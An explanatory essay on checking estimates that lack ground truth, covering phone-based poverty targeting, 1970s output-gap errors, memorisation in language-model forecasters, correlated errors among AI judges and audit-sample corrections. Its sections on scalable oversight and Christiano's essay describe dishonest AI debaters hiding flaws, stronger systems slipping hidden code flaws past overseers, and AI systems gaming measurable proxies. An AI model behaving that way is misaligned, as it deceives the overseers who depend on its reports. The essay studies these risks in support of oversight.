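Surveys go out of date too. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses 9 percentage points of accuracy for every year since its data were collected. If the share of poor households that the test finds in Togo fell at that rate, a new phone model would find more of them once the test's data were about a year and a half old. A ministry should therefore compare a phone model with the register it actually has, which may be five years old.

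Phone models are also quick only if governments have prepared them in advance. According to GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025), setting up such a system takes 6 to 18 months, compared with 4 to 6 months for one of the charity's usual in-person programmes. Most of the extra time goes on permissions, agreements with phone companies and payment systems. Once set up, the system can identify recipients within days or even seconds. In Malawi, GiveDirectly enrolled 35 per cent of recipients by phone and the rest in person, which halved the cost of adding each person.

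Recipients may not accept the result as fair. In Bangladesh, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the selection fair when their neighbours chose the recipients at a meeting than when a model using phone data did, although the meetings found fewer of the poorest households. The comparison is rough because the researchers explained almost nothing about the model, and because the two payments differed greatly in size and timing.

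### The output gap and the inflation of the 1970s

A central bank that acts on a wrong estimate affects everyone who borrows, saves or earns a wage, whereas each wrong score in Togo affected one person's payments.

Central banks often use the output gap, the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below its potential, meaning the most it can produce without pushing up inflation. Nobody can observe potential output, so economists estimate it from past trends and revise the estimate for years. In 1993 the American economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule that uses the gap to set interest rates:

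interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) applied the Taylor rule to the figures published in the 1970s and got interest rates close to those the Federal Reserve set. Today's data for the same years give much higher rates, which makes it look as if following the rule would have prevented that decade's high inflation. The rates differ because the official estimates at the time made the economy look much weaker than it was. They put the output gap about 2 percentage points too low in 1969 and more than 10 points too low by 1975. The rule gives the gap a weight of one half, so these errors lowered the recommended interest rate by about 1 point in 1969 and more than 5 points by 1975.

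Most of the error came from overestimating potential output. Officials in 1970 expected it to grow by 4.3 per cent a year, in line with the previous two decades, but actual growth between 1970 and 1998 averaged 2.8 per cent. If potential grows 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than assumed, the estimate of its level will be more than 7 per cent too high after five years. Officials also assumed that unemployment could fall to 4 per cent without raising inflation, while later estimates put the safe level at about 6 per cent.

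The estimates influenced at least one close decision. In August 1970 the Federal Reserve's policy committee was split six to six over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because output was forecast to be 5.5 to 6 per cent below potential by the following spring, and the committee eased.

A lasting error of this size leads to lasting inflation. When inflation is steady, the interest rate in Taylor's rule equals inflation plus 2, so the last two terms must cancel out:

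inflation − 2 = −(estimated output gap)

If the true gap is zero but officials believe it is −6 per cent, inflation settles at 8 per cent instead of 2.

Other economists dispute how much the bad estimates mattered. Levin and Taylor (2013), in *Falling Behind the Curve*, argue that the official estimates became politicised in the 1970s and that policymakers stopped taking them seriously. In 1975 the official estimates implied that output was about 15 per cent below potential, almost as bad as in the Great Depression. A statistical trend fitted to the data available at the time puts output only about 6 per cent below potential.

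Bordo and Orphanides (2013), in *Discussion of "Falling Behind the Curve"*, record how economists at a conference responded. Matthew Shapiro agreed that some people at the Federal Reserve had ignored the estimates, and recalled that its chairman, Arthur Burns, used to speak of the "so-called natural rate" of unemployment. Jeremy Rudd replied that people at the time used the official figures, and that the statistical method Levin and Taylor preferred had not yet been invented. Christina Romer thought the bad estimates were a symptom of bad ideas, above all the belief that monetary policy could do little about inflation.

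*The Great Inflation of the Seventies* (Nelson, 2004) makes a similar case from American and British newspapers and interest rates. Politicians and officials in both countries blamed inflation on factors such as trade unions and oil prices, and neglected monetary policy. Nelson accepts the bad estimates only as an additional cause. Even after allowing for the output gaps that officials saw at the time, British interest rates rose by only about a third of a point for every extra point of inflation, and wrong gap estimates cannot explain such a weak response to inflation itself. In the United States, the same allowance raises the estimated response to more than one point, so bad gap estimates probably did more damage there.

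The problem persisted after the 1970s, even with better data. Orphanides and Simon van Norden find in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* that revisions to the gap are typically about as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision comes from the trend, which is hardest to estimate for the most recent months, the ones a central bank needs.

### How strongly should a government react?

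In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should usually do less than the best guess implies. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points. Each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points on average, but this effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The bank wants to keep its average squared miss small:

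average squared miss = (2 − 0.5 × rise)² + (0.25 × rise)²

A rise of 4 points would be exactly right on average, but the uncertainty grows with the size of the rise, and the average squared miss is 1.0. With a rise of 3.2 points, the bank expects to fall 0.4 points short, but the average squared miss is only 0.8, the lowest possible. In general,

share of the full response = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the effect / average effect)²)

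which here is 1 / (1 + 0.5²), or 80 per cent.

Brainard's rule deals with uncertainty about a policy's effect, not errors in a nowcast. If the nowcast is already the best possible guess, its error adds the same amount to the average squared miss whatever the bank does, so that error is no reason to do less. But a noisy raw estimate is not the best guess. If its errors are unrelated to the true gap and typically as large as the gap itself, the best guess is half the estimate. A bank that halved the weight on the gap in Taylor's rule would also halve the damage from a lasting error. If the estimated gap stayed at −6 per cent while the true gap was zero, inflation would settle at 5 per cent instead of 8.

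Caution can also be a mistake, because Brainard's calculation treats each decision as separate and assumes that waiting does not make the problem worse. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation in three episodes between 1968 and 1980. According to Levin and Taylor, each time it stopped tightening when the economy shrank, before inflation had returned to its starting level. People's expectations of long-run inflation rose from about 1 per cent in the early 1960s to about 4.5 per cent in 1970 and more than 8 per cent in 1980. They fell for good only after the Federal Reserve kept policy tight through the recession of 1981 and 1982.

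Officials can be cautious about the output gap and still be firm about inflation. The government measured consumer prices every month and did not revise the index later, while the gap could not be observed and had to be guessed. Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, concludes that both prices and employment would probably have done better if officials had focused on inflation and stopped steering by the economy's potential.

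### When to use the estimate

An estimate only has to be better than what the government would otherwise do, and the alternatives can be poor. Novissi's original occupation rule would have found fewer of the rural poor than a lottery. Sharing the $4 million rural budget equally among the 154,238 people who had registered would have needed no estimate, but each would have received only $26. In simulations by Aiken and colleagues, every targeting method did more good than equal shares if the size of the payment was well chosen. Waiting for a full register would have left everyone without help during the pandemic. Where a recent register exists, the case for a phone model is much weaker.

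Whether the government can undo a mistake matters as much as how likely the mistake is. A ministry that finds its model has missed a village can start paying the village next month, but it cannot give children back the meals they missed. An unchecked estimate is safest to use when the decision would be the same across the whole range of plausible errors. Suppose sending grain to a district early costs 1 million dollars and prevents 10 million dollars' worth of harm if there is a famine. Sending it is worthwhile if the chance of famine is above 10 per cent, so a model that puts the chance at 40 per cent could overstate it almost fourfold and the decision would still be right. If the grain cost 3.5 million dollars, the threshold would be 35 per cent, and even a small overestimate could make the decision wrong.

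The people who choose the model rarely bear the consequences of its errors. If the ministry sends unneeded grain, it has wasted money and has to explain why. But if the model misses a famine, families in the district go hungry, and without a survey the ministry may never find out. A ministry that counts only the errors it has to answer for will therefore send grain too rarely.

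## Can an AI system be checked when there is no baseline to check it against?

A ministry that cannot survey its districts this year may test its model on earlier years, for which it has survey results. This is a fair test of a simple regression, because the analyst can withhold the test years' results when fitting it. But a language model's training data may already include the published figures, which would make the test unfair.

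### Why tests on the past mislead

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict whether American growth would exceed 2.5 per cent in each past quarter, and told it to ignore anything it knew from after 2010. It was right for 97.6 per cent of the quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent of those after, so the instruction did not lower its accuracy. For quarters after October 2023, when its training data ended, it was right 40 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be expected to be right 50 per cent of the time, though there were only a few such quarters.

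Hiding names and dates does not reliably prevent a model from relying on memory. GPT-4o identified the furniture firm Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from the transcript of an investor call with all names, numbers, places and dates removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that testing a model on data it may have memorized cannot separate skill from memory, because either could produce a right answer. A wrong answer is also inconclusive, since the model may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome.

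*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that language models can reproduce some recent statistics precisely but mix the first published figures with later revisions, which obscures what officials knew at the time. Web search can also reveal later events, even when it is limited to earlier dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-limited search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the question only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

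An AI system's forecasts can be much less accurate in real time than in simulations of past dates. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's real-time forecasts of American inflation and found them largely inaccurate and out of date, although its forecasts for simulated past dates had been about as good as standard benchmarks.

One remedy is a model whose training text stops at a known date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with versions also trained on later text. For one model, the version with later text was about a sixth better at predicting share returns from headlines. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) made a similar comparison for the economy. Given only a date, six of seven modern models were better at distinguishing strong quarters from weak ones than models that could not have been trained on the outcome.

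This memory did not measurably improve a GDP nowcast when the models read central bank statements as one of its inputs. But the test covered only 50 quarters, so the researchers could reliably detect only a cut in error of at least roughly 9 to 13 per cent, and the estimated gains were a few per cent. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing for memory directly instead of looking for its effect on forecasts.

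### A live test of nowcasting agents

The cleanest test collects the estimate before anyone has published the answer. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such test, called LiveMacroEval. Four language-model agents with web search estimated sixteen American indicators, including GDP, inflation, unemployment and home sales, every hour until the official figure came out. The main test covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

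The overall score gives more weight to indicators whose surprises have moved share prices most in the past. A score of zero means the agent did as well as the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists. GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger of two Qwen models scored about −0.03, and the smaller Qwen model scored −0.12. The score is crude because it compares each agent's implied surprise with the actual movement in share prices, which also depends on many other things.

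The agents did relatively well on production and housing but badly on inflation, where the economists were hard to beat. The economists' consensus forecast was within 0.1 percentage points of annual consumer price inflation in four of five months. Three of the agents beat the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow in simulated betting on growth, but all those bets were on a single GDP figure.

These scores depend on the official releases. Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5 keep estimating for five days after each release. Its estimates of March unemployment were between 4.40 and 4.45 per cent before publication and moved to the official 4.3 per cent within a day of it. An evaluator who ran the test a week late would have measured almost no error. In a country that had stopped measuring unemployment, the estimates would have stayed at about 4.4 per cent and nobody could have scored them.

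### Checks that need no ground truth

Some errors show up without any measurement, because the numbers contradict each other. National accounts have to add up, and so do the parts of a population:

adults = employed + unemployed + not looking for work

A nowcast that breaks this identity must be wrong somewhere, but one that satisfies it can still contain errors that offset each other. Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs, 40 are unemployed and 360 are not looking for work. If a model counts 20 of the unemployed as not looking, the total is still 1,000, but the unemployment rate falls from 6.3 to 3.2 per cent. The check is also worthless if the model calculates one group by subtracting the others from the total, because the groups then always add up.

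Probabilities have to fit together too. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collect 1.20 dollars and pay out at most one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. For an event with stated probability p and its opposite with stated probability q, it is

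inconsistency = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

This value is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6, which counts as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58 per cent of the questions taken from prediction markets.

Consistency partly predicted accuracy across the forecasters tested. The most predictive single check compared the chance of two events both happening with the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation with later forecasting errors of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another, partly because better models tend to be better at everything. The simple check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

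A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question passes seven of the ten consistency checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers for consistency, the answers did better on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably become more accurate. An agency that selected or trained its nowcasting agent on these checks would soon have a consistent agent but would learn little about whether its nowcasts were right.

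### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Another approach uses the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy. Suppose a model was right for 80 per cent of surveyed villages, and its confidence was above 0.7 for the same share. If its confidence is above 0.7 for only 74 per cent of villages this year, the analyst estimates that accuracy has fallen to 74 per cent. Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2022 and proved that no method can estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assumptions about how the world has changed.

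In an invented example, 50 of 100 villages have tin roofs and 50 have thatch. Ten of the tin-roofed villages and 40 of the thatched ones are poor. A model that calls every thatched village poor and every tin-roofed village not poor is right 80 per cent of the time. Some years later, satellite images show that 70 of the villages have tin roofs.

| What happened | Villages now poor (%) | Model's accuracy (%) |
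|---|---|---|
| Villages with new tin roofs became as well off as those that already had them | 38 | 80 |
| Fewer villages are poor, but tin roofs are as common as before among the poor and among the rest | 17 | 80 |
| A charity gave tin roofs to 20 thatched villages picked at random, and nobody became richer | 50 | 68 |

The images are identical in all three cases, so the model's calculations are too. Statisticians call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift, and they have good methods for each. But they need to know which case they are facing, and they can't learn that from the images, so someone has to visit the villages or at least know about the charity.

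### Paying for agreement

Economists developed peer prediction to reward honest reports that nobody can verify. In the version that Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts someone else's. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a variant in 2013 that removes the reward for lazy agreement:

score = agreement about the same district − agreement about different districts

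Suppose two agents report whether food prices rose or fell in each district, and prices rose in half of them. The agents' score is the rate at which their reports match for the same district minus the rate at which they match for different districts. If both always answer "rose", both rates are 100 per cent and they score zero. If each checks local markets separately and is right 80 per cent of the time, their reports match 68 per cent of the time for the same district (0.8² + 0.2²) and 50 per cent of the time for different districts, so they score 0.18.

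Both agents could instead copy the same news site, which reports rises in half the districts but is wrong 40 per cent of the time. They would then always agree about the same district, and agree about different districts half the time. Their score would be 0.50, far higher than for honest observation. Peer prediction relies on people seeing different evidence, but two language models with the same search engine may see almost the same evidence.

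### Triple collocation

Earth scientists often have several measurements of the same thing and no way of knowing which is right. In 1998 the Dutch meteorologist Ad Stoffelen introduced triple collocation, which estimates the error of each of three measurements from how they vary together. If T is the unknown truth, and each measurement's average has been subtracted, the model is

X = a × T + error of X

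Y = b × T + error of Y

Z = c × T + error of Z

The scale factors a, b and c allow one instrument to exaggerate changes and another to dampen them. If the three errors are unrelated to the truth and to each other, any two measurements vary together only because both follow the truth. The covariance of X and Y is then a × b × Var(T), and the other two pairs work the same way. Multiplying two of the covariances and dividing by the third leaves a² × Var(T), the part of X's variance that comes from the truth. The rest must be error:

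error variance of X = Var(X) − Cov(X,Y) × Cov(X,Z) / Cov(Y,Z)

If the scale factors are 1, the true variance is 4 and each measurement has an error variance of 1, then every measurement has a total variance of 5 and every covariance is 4. The formula gives an error variance of 5 − 4 × 4 / 4 = 1, which is correct.

Now suppose X and Y each still have an error variance of 1, but 0.8 of it comes from a common source. Their covariance rises to 4.8.

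| | Independent errors | X and Y share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cov(X,Y) | 4 | 4.8 |
| Cov(X,Z) and Cov(Y,Z) | 4 | 4 |
| Estimated error variance of X | 1 | 0.2 |
| Estimated error variance of Y | 1 | 0.2 |
| Estimated error variance of Z | 1 | 1.67 |
| True error variance of each | 1 | 1 |

If X and Y are two AI wealth maps that were trained on the same old survey, and Z is a new set of interviews, the formula makes X and Y look five times as good as they are. It makes Z, the only independent source, look the worst. An official who trusted the calculation might cancel the interviews.

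Triple collocation works well when the instruments are independent. In *Summarizing multiple aspects of triple collocation analysis in a single diagram*, Siu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used it on haze over the western North Atlantic, where there was no ground station to compare with. Their data came from two instruments on a research aircraft and from a satellite. The instrument with the largest estimated error used software that assumed all particles were round, but other instruments on the campaign often detected sea salt and dust particles that were not.

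Independent measurements are hard to get, even from very different equipment. Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025), in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, matched about two million ocean wind readings from three kinds of satellite sensor and a weather model. The sensors rely on different physical principles, yet the errors of every pair were correlated, possibly because their makers had tuned them to the same reference data. In simulations, moderate bias and unusual wind patterns had little effect on the estimates, but correlated errors made them badly wrong.

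An estimate that blends several others can look almost perfect when it is tested against them. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) therefore leaves the weather dataset ERA5 out of its error calculation. ERA5 already included readings from weather balloons and satellites, two of the sources in the comparison, so its apparent error would have fallen towards zero. A government's "best estimate" that averages several nowcasts would look just as good if analysts tested it against those nowcasts.

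The method also misses any error that all three measurements share. Analysts first subtract each measurement's average, which removes any constant bias. If all three measurements are a fifth below the true value, the formula still returns the random error but does not reveal the shortfall. *Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors* (2019) applies similar algebra to machine-learning models and starts from the same limitation, that analysts can observe only the differences between estimates, which stay the same if every model raises its poverty estimate by five points.

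### When AI models check each other

Using a second model to check the first costs little, and companies already do this on a large scale. But both models can make the same mistake. The live test of nowcasting agents contains three clear examples, all from months when an indicator suddenly changed direction. The figures are monthly percentage changes.

| | Durable goods orders, February 2026 | Industrial production, March 2026 | Retail sales, March 2026 |
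|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Economists' consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

The four agents' estimates for industrial production were within 0.15 percentage points of each other, but all were wrong by at least 0.65 points. An official who used their agreement to gauge uncertainty would have been very confident that output was growing. The agents' estimates were also too close to the recent trend in the other two cases, although they disagreed with each other on durable goods.

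Shared errors are common in other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

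An AI model used to judge another model counts a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

How often two models both accept a false claim depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

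both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and a second accepts 5 per cent, both will accept 0.5 per cent of them if their errors are independent, and 2.9 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. In the example, a correlation of 0.26 would reduce shared errors to 2.2 per cent. In their data, however, mixing families hardly helped. It lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of classifier, and raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

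They also devised a way to prove, without knowing any of the correct answers, that two models share some errors. They show each model two statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose that in 10 of 100 such pairs both models accept the false statement, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The test then certifies 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4 because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent.

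In one comparison, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test could certify that at least 11 per cent were false. The test finds fewer errors when the models are more consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank shared errors above correct agreements. It ranked them correctly 82 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64 to 66 per cent of the time on new kinds, where chance would give 50 per cent.

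Adding more judges has little effect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

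Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy should have reached about 94 per cent by majority vote. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. These were mostly models from 2025. Newer ones make fewer errors, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, their remaining errors will overlap more.

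Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the loss. Kohli also cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that if the judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no statistical correction can reduce the ground truth needed by more than half.

Checking by AI can still improve an estimate. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team in which one copy of the model coordinated, one did research and one verified the results. The single agent scored −0.080 and the team +0.020. The team departed less from the economists' consensus, and when it did, it was more often in the right direction (54 per cent of releases, compared with 38 for the single agent). Every agent used the same base model, so the gain did not come from independent knowledge. The researchers suggest that reconciling two estimates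 may have moderated overconfident ones. They could confirm the improvement only once the official figures arrived.

### Can a weaker supervisor check a stronger model?

Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways that people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

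Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about long stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote passages, which a program verified. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent and AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent. In a larger set of tests that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that judges did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on other tasks were mixed.

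Debate between two AI systems is well suited to checking a nowcast that an agent has pieced together from news reports, price lists and satellite images. One system could argue that poverty has risen and the other that it hasn't, and an official could see that one of them had counted the same flood twice or used prices from the wrong year. Decomposition similarly helps by splitting a hard question into parts that a person can check, such as whether the code dropped any rural districts.

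Debate between two AI systems can fail as a check when an argument is long and its flaw is spread thinly across many steps. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could make arguments so tangled that the honest debater knew there was an error but could not find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the second debater attaches probabilities to the parts of the argument instead of having to find the flaw. They proved that the honest debater wins, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

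Another approach is to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, far outperformed that model and came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. A strong model can do this when the weak model's errors are scattered, because such errors do not fit the patterns it has already learned, but it may learn errors that are systematic. Gorbett and colleagues cite evidence from Goel and colleagues that this kind of training works less well when the two models are similar.

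In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseer widens. They measured the gap on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Against a system 400 points stronger, the overseer succeeded 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only 10 per cent of the time at catching hidden flaws in computer code. These games had known answers, so they are only a rough guide to how well an official would do against a persuasive but mistaken economic AI agent.

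Even perfect oversight is limited by the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is true / chance of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose two AI systems debate whether 30 or 40 per cent of a district's households were poor last March. If the satellite images, phone records and news reports would look the same either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence does not change the odds, however clever the debaters are. An honest debate should then end with both systems conceding that they can't tell. That result would be useful because it stops a ministry from acting on false precision. The debaters might also identify which villages an audit sample should visit, but somebody would still have to go there and survey the households.

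### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like*, an essay on how a whole society could come to steer by the wrong numbers. He starts by observing that some goals are easy to pursue by trial and error because the results are easy to measure. For example, a campaign can test which message wins votes much more easily than it can test which message helps voters judge the candidates well.

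Machine learning is very good at trial and error when the result can be measured, so it improves people's ability to reach measurable goals more quickly than their ability to reach other goals. Governments and companies respond by choosing measurable proxies for those other goals, such as reported crimes for safety or stated satisfaction for a good life. At first this makes people better off. As the systems become more powerful, they find ways to improve the proxy without advancing the goal. Reported crime falls because victims stop reporting, and then because the figures hide police failures.

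Under Goodhart's law, such measures become less reliable once they are used as targets. Christiano adds that society may lose the ability to notice and correct this, because officials investigate with the help of the same kinds of systems, every institution does well by its own measures, and nothing obviously breaks at any one moment. A ministry would be a small version of this if its budget depended on reducing modelled poverty and its auditors used AI trained on the same data.

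The economist Robin Hanson replied in April 2019 that this is a familiar problem, in which an agent such as a manager or lawyer has different interests from the person who hired them. Economists have studied it for decades, and Hanson saw no general finding that smarter agents leave their employers worse off. People hire experts they cannot fully check and usually benefit. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this research and concluded that it settles little, partly because its models seldom include an agent far more capable than its employer.

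AI may also make ground truth cheaper to collect, because it can transcribe interviews, translate questionnaires and find inconsistencies in a register. People have information that does not depend on the nowcast, too. A family knows whether it has enough to eat, and can tell a journalist or vote against the government. This is a strong check on estimates of hunger in a country with a free press, but a weak one on estimates of quantities that nobody experiences directly, such as the national poverty rate or the output gap.

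The argument is hard to test because it includes no rate at which proxies should fail. The closest evidence is mixed. Disclosing the formula in the Nairobi phone experiment made the standard model worse but not useless, and enforcement in the Amazon worked even though clearings became smaller. Researchers could tell in both cases because they had measurements independent of the system under test. Christiano's scenario requires such measurements to disappear or become targets themselves. They can disappear without any pressure from AI, as happened when the US government cancelled the contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys to save money.

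## How much fresh measurement keeps the estimates reliable?

A ministry that has lost its national survey can still check a nowcast by interviewing a few hundred randomly chosen households and comparing their answers with the model's predictions. It can also use this audit sample to correct the national figure, subtracting 3 points if the predictions for the audited households were 3 points too high on average. Canada checks its harvest model with a full farm survey every November, but a much smaller sample can be enough for a national average.

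### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

corrected average = average of N predictions − average error in n audited cases

Each error is the prediction minus the measured value. The standard error of the result is

√(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

In an invented example, a model predicts the wealth of 10,000 randomly chosen households on a scale from 0 to 100. The predictions average 40, with a standard deviation of 17. Interviewers visit another 200 randomly chosen households and find that the model's predictions for them are 3 points too high on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The corrected average is 37, with a standard error of √(10² / 200 + 17² / 10,000), or 0.73, and a 95 per cent interval of about 35.6 to 38.4.

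If true wealth has a standard deviation of 20, interviewers working without a model would have to visit about 750 households to get the same precision, since 20 / √750 is also 0.73. The audit needs fewer visits because it only has to estimate the model's average error, and errors vary less between households than wealth does. An analyst who skipped the audit and treated the 10,000 predictions as measurements would get a very narrow but wrong interval of 39.7 to 40.3.

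*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method's formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the link. Because the audited households are chosen at random, the corrected estimate is right on average however bad the model is, and the model's quality affects only the estimate's precision.

### When the model is too weak to help

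An accurate model saves many interviews and a weak one saves hardly any. If the predictions cover a very large number of people and the analyst gives them the best possible weight, then

equivalent number of interviews without a model = n / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of variation explained. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports R² for models that predict how poor households are in nine African countries. With a simple linear model, it ranged from 0.12 in Ethiopia to 0.50 in Burkina Faso. The table adds the best of the phone-based models of food security.

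| Model | R² | Interviews alone that would match 200 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.75 | 800 |
| Household poverty, Burkina Faso | 0.50 | 400 |
| Household poverty, Ethiopia | 0.12 | 227 |
| Food security from phone records | 0.03 | 206 |

With the original formula, a poor model can even do harm. If its errors vary more than wealth itself, the corrected average is less precise than the plain average of the interviews. A later version, called PPI++, therefore gives the model a weight, λ:

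corrected average = interview average + λ × (average of all predictions − average prediction for audited cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model. The analyst estimates the best λ from the audit.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPI++ always improves on interviews alone only when the audit is large, because a small audit gives a poor estimate of λ. The PPI++ paper had claimed that it always does. When the data follow a normal distribution, the model helps only if the correlation between its predictions and the truth is above 1 / √(n − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 interviews and 0.19 for 30. The correlations for food security in the phone studies were between 0.04 and 0.17, so adding those predictions to 30 interviews would probably have made the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* also finds that using the same interviews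 to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small.

### An accurate model with wide intervals

To decide which villages to pay, a ministry needs to know how wrong each village's prediction could be, and a corrected national average doesn't show that. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Point Predictions*, using Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) data collected between about 1990 and 2020 from about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. They trained a neural network on satellite images and night lights to predict each neighbourhood's score on the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed possessions to 100 for one with all of them.

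The model's R² was 0.75 in places outside its training data, close to the 0.76 reached by the best of eight earlier papers. Yet its typical 90 per cent prediction interval was 28.7 points wide. Centred on the average score, that interval would run from 18.1 to 46.8, which covers about 40 per cent of all the neighbourhoods in the data. Households at the low end have basic floors and few possessions, while those at the high end have televisions and refrigerators.

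A model can have a high R² and still have wide intervals because R² measures its errors relative to the differences between neighbourhoods, which are very large in Africa. At an R² of 0.75, the standard deviation of the errors is still half that of wealth. Other models with a similar R² on the same kind of data must have errors about as large, even if their makers publish no intervals.

The errors matter most near a cutoff. With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's single best predictions misclassified 20 per cent of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13 per cent of those above it. A programme that paid every neighbourhood with a predicted score of 20 or less would have missed a fifth of the poor ones.

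### How conformal calibration works

For each neighbourhood, the network predicted an interval that the true score had a 5 per cent chance of falling below and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These intervals should have contained 90 per cent of the true scores but contained only 79.5 per cent. Pettersson and colleagues widened them using conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's rough measure of uncertainty into intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate.

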